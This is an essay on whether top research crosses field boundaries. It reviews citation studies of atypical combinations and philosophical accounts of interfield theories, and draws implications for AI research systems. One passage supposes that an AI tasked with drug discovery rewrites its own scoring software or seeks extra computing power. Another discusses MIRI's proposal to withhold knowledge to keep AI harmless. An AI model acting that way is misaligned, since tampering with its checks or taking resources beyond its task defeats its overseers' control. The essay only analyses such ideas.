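# Do the best scientists cross field boundaries? The evidence, and what it predicts for AI systems built to succeed at research

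## The argument, and what it means by a field, a crossing and top performance

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the nuclear chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel argued in *Science* that an asteroid had caused the mass extinction that ended the dinosaurs. Their main evidence was a thin layer of clay from Gubbio, Italy, that contained about 600 times as much iridium as the limestone around it (Berkeley Lab, 2010). Iridium is almost absent from the Earth's crust but common in asteroids.

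A question about fossils, a geologist's rock samples and a measuring technique from nuclear chemistry met in one paper. Cases like this feed an old idea, that the best science pays little attention to the borders between fields. Some writers on artificial intelligence go further and expect that a system built to be very good at research would pay them little attention too. The argument has four steps:

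1. The highest-performing research joins fields more than ordinary research does.
2. It does so because the problems and methods of the fields connect, and not because of how people measure impact or who gets the chance to cross.
3. A system that its developers optimize hard for research success would find and use the same connections.
4. So a system that its developers hold to one field would fall short of the best work in it, and the name of a field would not limit what a capable system learns or does.

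Step 1 can be settled by counting. Step 2 is a causal claim and much harder to settle. Papers that join fields might do well because two audiences can cite them, or because only established researchers can take the risk. Step 3 applies a finding about people to machines. Step 4 draws two conclusions, one about how well a confined system would perform and one about whether it would stay confined, and a reader could accept either without the other.

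Defenders of steps 3 and 4 want opposite things. The astrophysicist Shirley Ho founded Polymathic AI, a nonprofit collaboration that builds large AI models for the natural sciences, and she wants a single model to cover all of them. Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, writes that "nature does not obey disciplinary boundaries" and that understanding a planet or a human body takes several fields at once. She also calls the benefit of cross-field training a hypothesis, and thinks researchers have yet to work out how to measure it. Early tests in fluid dynamics support her. Models first trained on biological fluids or ocean simulations did better on flows in aerodynamics or astrophysics. But these are all fluids, so the tests only show transfer between closely related problems. Ho's plan for crossing fields also involves years of deliberate work on shared datasets, which conflicts somewhat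 with the idea in step 3 that a strong system would find the connections for itself.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a moratorium on frontier AI development, regards the same tendency as a danger. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) contains the most compact statement of steps 3 and 4: "The facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world." MIRI argues that an AI that keeps improving at medicine must eventually start to reason about that larger world, but that a good deal of progress is possible before then. It imagines a weak AI that extracts bare medical facts from the literature into a special-purpose language, and a second AI that learns from those facts alone. Such a system might get as far as cures for cancer before the first warning signs. So MIRI's version of step 4 applies to a system that its developers push without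 limit, and leaves room for a narrow one that does very useful work. The note supports this with reasoning but no experiment.

### Three things that can pass through a boundary

People who call the boundaries between fields porous can mean that knowledge passes through them, that researchers do, or that actions do.

Knowledge crosses a field boundary when a fact, a method or an idea from one field is used in another. Neutron activation analysis, the technique Asaro and Michel used to measure tiny concentrations of elements, crossed into the study of extinctions in this way. Researchers cross when someone who made a career in one field takes up the problems of another, as Luis Alvarez did after winning a Nobel Prize for particle physics. His co-authors mostly stayed within their own fields. In a later account in *Physics Today*, he introduces them as a professor of geology and two experts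 in neutron activation analysis, and each contributed roughly that expertise.

Actions cross a field boundary when a person or AI system with a task in one field takes steps that belong to another. An AI system asked to find a better drug might rewrite the software that scores its candidates, or try to get more computing power. People wouldn't normally call either step interdisciplinary research.

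Evidence of crossing in one sense isn't by itself evidence of crossing in another. Citation studies track the movement of knowledge, while career studies track the movement of people. The 1980 paper shows that knowledge can move between distant fields even when three of four authors stay in their own. A model that has learned all of chemistry and biology but can only return text to a chemist has crossed in knowledge, but it can act only through the chemist. A badly informed program with wide permissions on a computer network can act widely but knows little. MIRI's proposal links knowledge to action. It would keep programming, human psychology and game theory out of the training data, in the hope that a system without that knowledge stays harmless for longer. That may be right, but the link is a separate claim that citation counts can't establish.

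### Fields, and the journals that stand in for them

*Interfield Theories* (Darden and Maull, 1977), a philosophy of science paper about how one theory can link two fields, gives the definition of a field that best fits the argument. Darden and Maull define a field as an area of science with a central problem, facts that bear on the problem, expectations about what sort of explanation would solve it, and techniques. A field often has concepts, laws and theories as well, though it can exist without a theory. The central problem of genetics, for example, is to explain patterns of inheritance, and its classical technique is breeding. Cytology, the study of cells, mainly uses the microscope. Darden and Maull left departments and learned societies out of the definition because they wanted to follow changes in ideas. In these terms, a crossing happens when a fact, technique or explanation from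 one field is applied to the central problem of another.

Fields of this kind have no fixed boundaries. Darden and Maull expected them to emerge, evolve and sometimes cease to exist, and did not assume that they are mutually exclusive. Fields can also contain other fields. Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, point out that citation analysis, bibliometrics (the statistical study of publications), information science and the social sciences could each count as a field, depending on the level one prefers. They call the choice of level a normative decision with no objective answer. A paper that crosses a boundary at one level may therefore stay within one field at the next level up.

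Nobody can read millions of papers and write down the central problem of each, so citation studies use the journal, or a category of journals, to stand in for the field. Shu, Ma and colleagues (2020) explain in *Classifications of science and their effects on bibliometric evaluations* that most schemes sort journals because sorting individual papers into disciplines is conceptually and technically difficult. The two main citation databases provide ready-made schemes. Web of Science has about 250 categories, and Scopus has 27 broad areas divided into more than 300 fields.

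Classifying papers by journal alone would leave the asteroid paper from the opening case, one of the best-known crossings in modern science, without a field. It appeared in *Science*, and Web of Science puts broad journals like it in a category called Multidisciplinary Sciences, which Waltman and van Eck note clearly does not represent a field. Analysts often fix this by classifying the papers in such journals one by one.

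Papers in ordinary journals can also be assigned to the wrong field. Shu, Julien and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing journal and paper level classifications of science*, classified the same papers by journal and individually, and concluded that journal schemes could misclassify almost half of them. Wang and Waltman (2015), in *Large-Scale Analysis of the Accuracy of the Journal Classification Systems*, looked for journals with weak citation ties to their own category, or strong ones to a category that did not include them. They found that Web of Science classified journals significantly more accurately than Scopus.

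The categories are also very uneven in size. Scopus puts 23% of journals under Medicine. *Periodical embeddings uncover hidden interdisciplinary patterns in the subject classification scheme* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) grouped journals by citation patterns instead, and its largest group held 6%. This grouping separated oncology from cardiology, which Scopus puts together, and combined most journals in chemistry and chemical engineering, which Scopus separates. So under the 27 Scopus areas, a cancer researcher who borrows from cardiology crosses no boundary, while a chemist who cites a chemical engineer crosses one that hardly exists in practice.

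Classifying each paper individually would help, but it would not solve the problem. *Comparing paper level classifications across different methods and systems* examined papers in *Nature* and found that the field given by a machine-made scheme matched the publisher's own subject labels for only 27% of them.

Random misfiling of this kind would mostly make a real link between crossing and success look weaker, so it gives little reason to doubt a study that finds the link anyway. Uneven categories are a bigger problem because they can make crossing look common in one part of science and rare in another, whatever the researchers there are doing.

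### Citations, hit papers and normalization

Step 1 also needs a measure of "best". Nearly all the large studies use the citation count, the number of later papers that list a paper in their references. This measures attention, since a citation from a critic counts as much as one from an admirer. The asteroid paper, for example, met immediate resistance from scientists who favored a volcanic explanation. The count also depends on what the database covers. Waltman (2015) reports in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* that Web of Science and Scopus underrepresent the social sciences and humanities and overrepresent journals in English.

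A hit paper is one of the most cited papers of its year, and the cut-off determines which papers qualify. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) studied 17.9 million papers and counted as hits the 5% with the most citations in the eight years after publication, or about 900,000 papers. Most of these must be solid, useful papers that are little known outside their specialty, rather than the discoveries people have in mind when they speak of the top level of science.

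Researchers in some fields cite far more than researchers in others, and old papers have had longer to collect citations. Analysts correct for both by normalization, which compares a paper with others from the same field and year:

normalized score = citations of the paper ÷ average citations of papers from the same field and year

A paper with 30 citations scores 3 if the average in its field and year is 10, and 0.75 if the average is 40. The other common method ranks papers within their field and year and takes the top 10%, 5% or 1%.

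Correcting for field is difficult when a paper joins two fields, because it is unclear which field's average to use. Suppose the paper with 30 citations connects geology, where the average is 10, and cell biology, where the average is 40 (both numbers are invented). It counts as a success if it appears in a geology journal and as below average if it appears in a cell biology journal, even with the same text and the same readers. A database that assigns most crossing papers to the less-cited field would therefore produce false evidence for step 1, and one that assigns most of them to the more-cited field would hide a real effect. Defining fields more narrowly does not solve the problem. Waltman and van Eck describe correcting at narrower and narrower levels, from information science to scientometrics to citation analysis to theoretical work on citation analysis, until every difference counts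 as noise.

### Reading a reference list

Most studies judge whether a paper joins fields by what it cites. *Co‐citation in the scientific literature* (Small, 1973) introduced the basic unit, the co-citation frequency of two documents, which is the number of later papers that cite both.

A hypothetical paper cites two articles from a geology journal, one from a palaeontology journal and one from a nuclear chemistry journal. These four references make six pairs (4 × 3 ÷ 2), and the paper adds one to each pair's co-citation count. If we replace each article with its journal, one pair is geology with geology, two are geology with palaeontology, two are geology with nuclear chemistry, and one is palaeontology with nuclear chemistry. Five of the six pairs join different journals. If the scheme groups geology and palaeontology together as earth science, only three of the six cross a field boundary.

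The list does not show what the nuclear chemistry reference is for. It may supply the method on which the whole paper rests, or it may be a courtesy in the introduction. A pair of journals from different categories is also not necessarily unusual. Uzzi and colleagues call a journal pair atypical when it occurs less often than expected by chance, and in the 1990s only 40.1% of the pairs that joined different disciplines met that test. A study of unusual combinations therefore does not measure the same thing as a study of interdisciplinary ones.

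### How many top papers cross, and how often crossing reaches the top

*Are top-cited papers more interdisciplinary?* (Chen, Arsenault and Larivière, 2015) compared the 1% most cited papers with lower-ranked papers, using an index that rises as the work spreads over more disciplines. The top 1% were more interdisciplinary in over 90% of specialties. This is good support for step 1 as worded, but it doesn't show how often a paper that crosses fields reaches the top, because the study didn't count the equally interdisciplinary papers that failed to.

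The two questions are linked by simple arithmetic. Write P(top | cross) for the chance that a crossing paper reaches the top, and P(cross | top) for the share of top papers that cross. Then

P(cross | top) ÷ P(cross) = P(top | cross) ÷ P(top)

If crossing papers are twice as likely as the average paper to become hits, they are also twice as common among hits as among papers in general. But the share of crossing papers that become hits can be very different from the share of hits that are crossing papers, and people tend to quote whichever sounds larger.

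In the data from Uzzi and colleagues, 6.7% of papers cited mostly familiar journal pairs and a few atypical ones. Of these papers, 9.11 in 100 became hits, compared with 5 in 100 of all papers. That is about 0.6 of the 5 hits in every 100 papers, so the most successful mix accounts for roughly one hit in eight. About nine in ten papers with this mix did not become hits. These figures don't show whether those papers did as well as ordinary ones or went almost unread, which matters to anyone deciding whether to attempt a crossing.

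Step 4 depends on the share of hits that crossed fields. If nearly all top papers did, a system confined to one field would have almost no route to the best work. Only one in eight hits had the mix, which is much weaker support. The mix is a rough proxy for crossing, and some of the other seven in eight will have crossed fields in ways it misses. But a rare kind of paper can have a large advantage even if most of the best work comes from elsewhere.

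## Interfield theories: how two fields come to share an explanation

Citation counts can show that papers with mixed sources do well, but not what the mixing contributed. Step 2 of the argument holds that the fields' problems and methods connect. Seeing what such a connection looks like requires following particular discoveries, as Darden and Maull did for three episodes in twentieth-century biology.

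### The parts of the account

Darden and Maull distinguish fields from theories. Genetics is a field, and the classical theory of the gene is a theory within it. They introduced the notion of an interfield theory, which explains the relation between things in two different fields.

Darden and Maull call the facts that bear on a field's central problem its domain, and the domain grows as the work succeeds. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance began as an answer to the problem of inheritance, and once geneticists had confirmed them, they became facts that a theory of the gene had to explain. A field begins at a roughly datable moment, when someone sees that a technique gives information about a problem and others take up the work. Mendel had both the problem and the technique in the 1860s, but his work did not start a continuing line of research. Darden and Maull therefore date genetics to 1900–1905,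 when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns independently rediscovered Mendel's law and William Bateson promoted his experimental approach.

They describe four ways in which one field can bear on another, and don't claim that the list is complete:

1. **Location.** Cytologists found where in the cell the geneticists' genes are.
2. **Physical nature.** Biochemists found what the repressor is made of. Geneticists had inferred the existence of this substance from experiments on bacteria.
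3. **Structure and function.** Physical chemists work out the shapes of molecules whose work in the cell biochemists describe.
4. **Cause and effect.** A change in the shape of certain enzymes, which physical chemists study, causes a change in their activity, which biochemists measure.

The types overlap, as the enzyme example is also a case of structure and function.

According to Darden and Maull, an interfield theory is "likely" to arise when scientists already know of some relation between two fields, the two fields try to explain different aspects of the same phenomenon, and questions about that phenomenon come up in one field that can't be answered with that field's concepts and techniques. These conditions describe a tendency and allow exceptions.

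### The chromosome theory, step by step

By 1900 many cytologists thought that the hereditary material sits in the chromosomes, the darkly staining bodies in the cell nucleus. Geneticists were meanwhile studying heredity by crossing plants and animals and counting the offspring with each trait. Some of them inferred from the proportions that paired units, later called genes, cause the traits.

Geneticists didn't know where genes were, because breeding experiments gave the proportions of offspring with each trait, and nobody could yet infer a physical location from those. Cytologists could see chromosomes but didn't know how any one of them affected a particular trait.

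The German zoologist Theodor Boveri came closest. Martins's *Did Sutton and Boveri Propose the So-Called Sutton-Boveri Chromosome Hypothesis?* describes his experiments on sea urchin eggs that two sperm had entered. Such an egg divides into four cells at once instead of two, and the chromosomes scatter unevenly among them. Of nearly 1,500 eggs, two developed normally. Boveri then shook eggs so that they divided into three cells, giving each cell a better chance of a complete set, and 58 of 719 developed normally. He concluded that the chromosomes differ and that normal development requires at least one of each kind. But losing a whole chromosome changes many of an embryo's traits at once, so the method couldn't connect a chromosome with a particular trait.

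Walter Sutton, a graduate student at Columbia University, studied a grasshopper with large cells. In *On the Morphology of the Chromosome Group in Brachystola Magna* (1902), he counted 23 chromosomes in its early germ cells. Apart from one odd chromosome, they formed eleven pairs matched in size, and the same sizes reappeared in successive cell generations. Each sperm cell received one member of every pair, and Sutton reasoned that the egg must supply the other. At the end of the paper, he suggested that this pairing and separation might be "the physical basis of the Mendelian law of heredity."

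Sutton seems to have gotten the idea from the other field. Martins reports that Sutton apparently made the connection after hearing Bateson lecture in New York in September 1902, and Sutton's paper is dated October 17. Bateson did not postulate genes.

Darden and Maull credit both Sutton, in 1903, and Boveri, in 1904, with the theory that the genes are in or on the chromosomes. The similarities that led to it, and the further ones that came out of it, are these:

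| Genes, from breeding | Chromosomes, from the microscope | How the match came about |
|---|---|---|
| Stay distinct from one generation to the next | Keep their number and relative sizes through many cell divisions | Known on both sides |
| Come in pairs | Come in pairs, one from each parent | Known on both sides |
| Partners separate when eggs and sperm form | Partners separate when eggs and sperm form | Known on both sides |
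| Different traits assort independently | Maternal and paternal chromosomes mix at random | Predicted for chromosomes |
| Some genes pass to offspring together | A cell has far fewer chromosomes than genes | Predicted for genes |
| Genes that usually travel together sometimes separate | Paired chromosomes intertwine at points called chiasmata | Chiasmata known, but of no known use |

The fourth row is a correction to cytology. According to Sutton, cytologists had assumed that the chromosomes an animal got from its mother stayed together as a set, as did those from its father, and that the two sets separated when the animal formed eggs or sperm. That can't be right if genes are on chromosomes, because Mendel's traits assort independently. A grasshopper with eleven pairs of chromosomes would make two kinds of sperm if the sets stayed intact, but 2¹¹, or 2,048, if the pairs separated independently.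 Cytologists went back to the microscope and found that the chromosomes are distributed at random.

Facts about chromosomes also led to a prediction about genes. In a species with eleven pairs of chromosomes, any twelve genes must include at least two on the same chromosome, and those two should tend to be inherited together. Sutton and Boveri therefore expected exceptions to independent assortment, and geneticists later found them.

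Linked genes were also found to separate occasionally. Cytologists had seen chiasmata but paid them little attention because they knew no function for them. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who led the main research group on fruit fly genetics, proposed that the chromosomes exchange parts at these points, and later work showed that they do. A result in genetics thus made a neglected observation in cytology important.

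Darden and Maull identify five functions of interfield theories in this and their other cases. An interfield theory introduces an idea of how two fields are related, answers questions that arise in one field but can't be answered within it, draws attention to neglected facts, predicts new facts for one or both fields, and opens new lines of research, which may lead to another interfield theory. The chromosome theory led to a new line of experiments that combined breeding with microscopy, and Morgan's co-worker Calvin Bridges was one of the most successful scientists doing them.

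The history was messier than this. Martins argues that crediting Boveri is unfair, since he published no such hypothesis in 1902 or 1903, and that no coherent chromosome hypothesis existed in those years. Darden and Maull cite a 1904 work by Boveri, so the two accounts differ less over him than the title of Martins's paper suggests. More important here, Martins found that many cytologists believed chromosomes merged into a continuous thread or a network between cell divisions, which would leave no lasting bodies to carry genes. Sutton claimed eleven pairs of chromosomes, but some of his drawings don't show the larger ones paired. Most scientists rejected the hypothesis at first. Edmund Wilson, the leading cytologist in whose laboratory Sutton worked, later recalled that he hadn't immediately grasped its full importance.

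The link between the fields was real, but in 1903 it was a conjecture that experts had reasons to doubt. This matters for citation studies because, for a paper published in 1903, the eight-year window that Uzzi and colleagues use would close in 1911, around when Morgan's group began to develop the theory.

### Two further cases: the operon and allosteric regulation

The bacterium *E. coli* makes large amounts of the enzymes that digest lactose only when certain related sugars, called galactosides, are present. Geneticists found mutants that made the enzymes all the time. The mutation lay in a gene they called *i*, at some distance from the genes for the enzymes.

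In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed an explanation, the operon theory. The *i* gene produces a substance, the repressor, that attaches to a stretch of DNA called the operator and stops the cell from reading the enzyme genes beside it. When galactosides bind to the repressor, it can't attach to the operator, and the cell starts to make the enzymes.

Genetic experiments couldn't show whether the repressor was a protein or a nucleic acid like RNA. Biochemists isolated it in 1966 by looking for something that binds galactosides, a property the operon theory had predicted from the genetic findings. It was a protein that bound to the operator and was absent or impaired in the mutants. This directly supports step 2. The biochemists knew what to look for because of the genetic work, and that advantage doesn't depend on citation counts.

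The five-year search for the repressor led to the next theory. Monod and his colleagues wanted to know how a galactoside could switch the repressor off, and noticed that the repressor's activity followed an S-shaped curve like that of hemoglobin and certain enzymes. In 1965 Monod, Jeffries Wyman and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed the theory of allosteric regulation, in which such a protein has separate binding sites for its target and for a small regulating molecule. When the regulating molecule binds, the whole protein changes shape, which changes how tightly it holds the target. The theory uses molecular structure, which physical chemists study, to explain a pattern of activity from biochemistry.

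Other scientists interpreted the same evidence differently, which shows that fields can share a problem without agreeing on what connects them. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent took the failure to find the repressor as a reason to propose a competing theory of the *i* gene, and the biochemist Daniel Koshland had his own account of how proteins change shape.

### Connection without reduction

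Philosophers of the time mostly thought about the relations between sciences in terms of reduction. Ernest Nagel held that one science reduces to another when its laws or theories can be derived from the other's. In 1958, Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed, as a working hypothesis, that science would be unified by successive reductions, from social groups down to elementary particles, each explaining things by the theory of their parts.

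The chromosome theory fits this picture badly. It joined cytology to genetics without reducing either to the other. Darden and Maull also point out that a field contains techniques and explanatory goals, and one can't deduce a technique from a theory. They leave open whether a theory in one field might sometimes follow from a theory in another. Their three cases didn't work that way, and they propose instead, as a working hypothesis, that a network of links between fields unifies science.

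They conclude that fields joined in this way "retain their separate identities", even when research in them becomes closely coordinated. Geneticists went on breeding flies after 1903, and cytologists went on using microscopes. Knowledge crossed the boundary between the fields without removing it, so such cases don't show that field boundaries break down at the top level.

One could object that successful links do create new fields, since cytogenetics grew up between cytology and genetics, and molecular genetics between genetics and biochemistry. Darden and Maull found this description needlessly complicated, although they grant that someone like Bridges might count as a member of such a field. The choice is partly a matter of labeling, but it affects the statistics, as the way citation databases classify these cases will show.

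Todd Grantham's *Conceptualizing the (Dis)unity of Science* (2004) treats unity as a matter of degree. Two fields become more integrated as the links between them grow in number or significance. Grantham distinguishes two kinds of unity, which he considers largely independent. Fields have theoretical unity when scientists understand how their objects, concepts and generalizations are connected. They have practical unity when one field's rules of thumb suggest hypotheses in the other, or when researchers find ways to combine two different kinds of data. His example is the classification of organisms by paleontologists and by biologists who study living species. Each group has data the other lacks, since fossils come with dates but preserve little soft tissue, while living species offer complete bodies and DNA but no direct record of the past.

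The distinction also applies to the asteroid paper. Its claim that an impact caused the extinctions is a theoretical link, of the cause-and-effect type, between astronomy and the history of life. Nuclear chemistry made a practical contribution, since Asaro and Michel measured iridium but no theory from their field was needed to explain the extinctions.

Darden returned to the subject with the philosopher Carl Craver in *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis* (2002), which studies how biochemists and molecular biologists worked out, in the 1950s and 1960s, how cells make proteins. The biochemists began at the end of the process, following radioactive amino acids through extracts of broken cells and working back to the steps that join them into protein. The molecular biologists began with DNA and worked forward. The two groups met at RNA. Biochemists found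 small RNA molecules that carry amino acids, and Francis Crick, working in molecular biology, had predicted that the cell would need an "adaptor" to match each amino acid to the genetic message.

Darden and Craver identify two reasoning strategies in this history. In schema instantiation, researchers start from an outline of the mechanism, such as DNA to RNA to protein, and look for the molecules that fill each role. In forward chaining and backtracking, they take a known molecule and its activity and ask what it could do next, or what must have come before it. Researchers use both strategies to look for gaps where one stage of the mechanism doesn't yet lead to the next.

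This makes the 1977 account more precise. In that account, fields meet where they share a phenomenon, but it gives little detail about where within the phenomenon they meet. In protein synthesis, they met at a gap that each side had approached from its own end. The case also fits the earlier conditions well, since both groups knew they were working on the same process. Some of the molecular biologists had come from physics, but the strategies don't require anyone to change fields.

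The separateness of fields can even be useful. Wylie (1999) replies to Oppenheim and Putnam in *Rethinking Unity as a 'Working Hypothesis' for Philosophy of Science*, arguing that archaeologists exploit the disunity of science. For example, a radiocarbon date and a date from pottery styles can check each other because they rest on largely different assumptions. Likewise, the first three matches in the chromosome theory table impressed Sutton and Boveri because cytologists and geneticists had worked out their columns independently. The matches would have been weaker evidence if one group had worked out both columns expecting them to agree.

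### Where the boundary is passable

These cases support a limited version of step 2. The connections between fields corrected a mistake about chromosomes, gave biochemists a way to find a protein, and identified a function for structures that cytologists had seen and ignored. None of these results depends on two audiences citing the same paper. Researchers can also cross fields before they are established, as Sutton did while still a student.

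The connections in these cases also depended on the particular fields involved. Genetics and cytology could be joined in 1903 because both concerned heredity and each had something the other lacked. Nothing in the account suggests that genetics and, say, geology could have been joined as fruitfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Science* (2007) opens by asking whether unity is a feature of reality or of the way we know it. Ho's remark that nature does not obey disciplinary boundaries is about reality. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that any two fields can answer each other's questions at a given moment.

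A field boundary can become passable in more places over time, however, and one with no way through in 1900 may have had several by 1965. Darden and Maull describe a chain in which the chromosome theory located the genes, later work identified them with segments of DNA, the operon theory used that knowledge, and allosteric regulation grew out of the operon theory. Each step supplied background knowledge that made the next one easier to propose.

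Techniques seem to move between fields more easily than theories. In the asteroid paper, nuclear chemistry and the study of extinctions shared no phenomenon, but the crossing still succeeded. Darden and Maull allow for this in their account of how fields begin, since a new field's techniques may already have been in use elsewhere. Their three conditions concern theories that explain a relation between fields, so they are not a rule for every kind of crossing.

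A larger weakness is the choice of cases. All three come from biology, all three succeeded, and the later two each built on earlier links in the same chain. Darden and Maull say that they have found one type of theory, common in modern biology, and that more cases are needed to see how far the analysis extends. They didn't look at pairs of fields that met the three conditions and produced nothing, or at proposed links that failed, so their account doesn't show how often a shared phenomenon leads to a successful theory. The study of top-cited papers has the same gap, because it left out the interdisciplinary papers that failed. Someone could test the conditions by listing pairs of fields that met them in, say, 1950 and checking what came of each.

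Citation data would be a poor substitute for such a test, because present-day categories group together some of the fields that were linked most successfully. Scopus includes cell biology in "Biochemistry, Genetics and Molecular Biology", one of its 27 broad areas. At that level, a paper proposing the chromosome theory or the operon theory today would cross no boundary, but one proposing the allosteric theory would, because Scopus puts physical chemistry under Chemistry. Methods that look for unusual pairs of journals would have a similar problem, because pairing a genetics journal with a cell biology journal is now ordinary.

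## Atypical combinations of earlier work

Whether a pair of journals is ordinary or unusual depends on how often scientists would cite the two together by chance. Uzzi and colleagues worked this out for the journals in Web of Science, and their findings provide much of the support for step 1 of the argument.

### How the score works

Uzzi and colleagues list the journal pairs in each paper's references, as in the co-citation example in the first section, and count how often each pair occurs across all papers published in a given year. With 15,613 journals, more than 122 million pairs are possible.

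A raw count doesn't show whether a pair is unusual, because two popular journals will often meet in a reference list by accident. To estimate how often, Uzzi and colleagues scrambled the citation network. If we picture each citation as a line from the citing paper to the cited one, the computer picks two lines at random and swaps their ends, so that each paper now cites what the other one cited. It swaps two lines only if they start in the same year as each other and end in the same year as each other. After enough swaps, every paper still has the same number of references and still receives the same number of citations in the same years, but who cites whom is random. They scrambled all 302 million citations in this way ten separate times and counted the journal pairs in each scrambled copy. The score of a pair is

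z = (observed count − average count in the scrambled copies) ÷ standard deviation of the counts in the scrambled copies

Suppose a geology journal and a nuclear chemistry journal occur together 30 times in some year (all these numbers are invented). The pair occurs 50 times in each of six scrambled copies, and 46, 48, 52 and 54 times in the other four. The average is 50 and the standard deviation is 2, so z = (30 − 50) ÷ 2 = −10. A score below zero makes the pair atypical. If the real count had been 70, the score would have been +10 and the pair conventional.

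Uzzi and colleagues illustrate the method with a 1980 chemistry paper, "Synthesis of the 5 Natural Cannabis Spirans", which cites 11 articles in the database and so has 55 pairs of references. One pair joins the journals *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia*. This pair occurred 454 times across all papers that year, compared with 256 expected by chance, and scored 21.55. Another pair, the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Life Sciences*, occurred about as often, 469 times, but it is atypical because scientists cite these journals so much that chance alone would have produced 3,147 occurrences. The pair of *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* is also atypical, with a score of −17.67.

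Uzzi and colleagues sort the scores for each paper's pairs from lowest to highest. The middle score is the paper's median conventionality. The score a tenth of the way up the list indicates how unusual the paper's least conventional pairs are, and if it is below zero, the paper has tail novelty.

One stray reference can give a paper tail novelty. In a list of n references, each reference is in n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a share of 2/n. The cannabis paper's one reference to *Life Sciences* is in 10 of the 55 pairs, or 18%. If all of a reference's pairs are atypical, it can push the tenth percentile below zero by itself in any list of up to about 20 references. In a list of 40, one reference is in only 5% of the pairs, so it would take three such references. The score doesn't measure whether any of them mattered to the work. Uzzi and colleagues adjusted for the number of references to check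 whether it explains their results, and the pattern stayed much the same.

### Conventional papers with an unusual tail

Most science was very conventional by this measure. Half of the papers from the 1990s had a median score above 99.5, and only 2.67% had a median below zero. Even for their more unusual combinations, only 40.7% of papers scored below chance.

Uzzi and colleagues call a paper's median conventionality "high" if it is in the upper half of all papers. Hardly any papers consist mainly of unusual combinations, so even a paper with "low" conventionality usually cites pairs of journals that are cited together much more often than chance would predict. The table shows the results for papers published from 1990 to 2000, where a hit is a paper in the top 5% by citations over eight years.

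| Median conventionality | Tail novelty | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 6.7% | 9.11 |
| High | No | 44% | 5.82 |
| Low | Yes | 26% | 5.33 |
| Low | No | 23% | 2.05 |

The shares in the two rows with tail novelty add up to 32.7% of papers, well below the 40.7% reported for the 1990s elsewhere in the article, so the two figures probably cover different sets of papers.

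Papers with tail novelty are hits more often than papers without it. Their hit rate is a little over 50% higher among the more conventional papers and more than twice as high among the less conventional ones. The largest group, conventional papers without tail novelty, also beats the average of 5 hits in 100. Only papers with neither quality do badly.

A finer analysis divided papers into eleven equal-sized groups by median conventionality, treated solo authors, pairs and larger teams separately, and adjusted for differences between fields. Papers with tail novelty had higher hit rates at every level of conventionality. The hit rate rose with conventionality until the 85th to 95th percentile and then fell. Hit rates were therefore highest for papers that were close to the most conventional end of science but added a few unusual sources. This is a much more modest kind of field crossing than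 the asteroid paper suggests.

It is also unclear whether a conventional reference list shows what a paper was built from or how its authors tried to persuade their colleagues. Uzzi and colleagues point out that scientists sometimes make new ideas look familiar on purpose. Newton presented his laws of gravitation with accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in developing them, and Darwin began the *Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds. If standard references are there to persuade, adding them to an unusual paper could help it succeed without making the research any better.

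Teams produce tail novelty more often than people working alone. It appeared in 36.1% of papers by solo authors, 39.8% by pairs and 49.7% by three or more authors, while median conventionality hardly differed. Larger teams also had more hits at almost every combination of novelty and conventionality. Uzzi and colleagues connect this with the burden of knowledge, the growing amount a researcher must learn to reach the frontier of a field. On this view, a team can cover more ground while each member remains a specialist. The asteroid paper worked like that, but the statistics count authors without measuring what each one knows, so three chemists from one laboratory count the same as three specialists from different fields.

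### Differences between fields

Uzzi and colleagues call this pattern "nearly universal". They tested it in 243 subfields, this time counting the top 5% of papers within each subfield as hits. Papers with both high conventionality and tail novelty had the highest hit rate in 64.4% of subfields, and papers with tail novelty but low conventionality had the highest in another 20.3%. But in 10.1% of subfields, papers with both high conventionality and tail novelty had the lowest hit rate, possibly because some subfields contain few such papers.

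Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Atypical combinations are confounded by disciplinary effects*, repeated the study with 12 million Scopus articles and conference papers from 2001 to 2010. They replaced the scrambled networks with a simpler formula that estimates the expected counts directly. The result was almost the same, with 9.59 hits per 100 papers for the best mix. Because the database, decade and calculation were all different, the basic pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the original method.

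They suspected, however, that part of it came from differences between fields. In the table above, a hit is a paper in the top 5% of the whole database, so fields where researchers cite heavily, such as biochemistry, supply more than their share of hits. If biochemists also tend to mix typical and atypical pairs, the mix will look successful even if it doesn't help any individual biochemist.

Boyack and Klavans found signs of differences between fields in the 20 journals that occur most often in co-citation pairs. Six physics journals appeared mostly in typical pairs, while nine journals in biochemistry and medicine appeared in many typical and many atypical ones, the combination linked to higher hit rates. They then recalculated the hit rates, counting the top 5% of papers in each discipline as hits. The best and worst groups stayed the same, but the gap between them became much smaller.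 Differences between fields therefore seem to explain some of the advantage, but not all of it.

Boyack and Klavans also found that three journals, *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, accounted for 9.4% of all atypical combinations. These journals publish work from many fields, so a cell biologist who cites a cell biology article in *Science* may create an atypical pair without leaving cell biology. Researchers working on fashionable problems probably cite these journals more than other researchers do, and their papers would be cited more anyway. This could explain some of the link between tail novelty and hits, though Boyack and Klavans didn't test how much.

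In *Co-citations in context*, Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019) object to how Uzzi and colleagues calculated what would happen by chance. When references are scrambled across all of Web of Science, one on quantum physics is as likely to be replaced by a given article on entomology as by a given article on quantum physics. But scientists mostly cite work in their own area. About 80% of the references in physical science papers are to the physical sciences, and about 90% of those in life sciences and biomedicine papers are to that area. One scramble against the whole database raised the number of genetics and heredity references in a set of 1985 applied physics papers from 1 to 1,496.

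Bradley and colleagues therefore restricted the swaps to papers on a single subject. They collected papers on immunology, metabolism and applied physics from 1985, 1995 and 2005, and scrambled the references within each collection 1,000 times. This baseline fitted the real reference lists much better. It also reclassified 28.6% of the journal pairs in immunology, from typical to atypical or the reverse.

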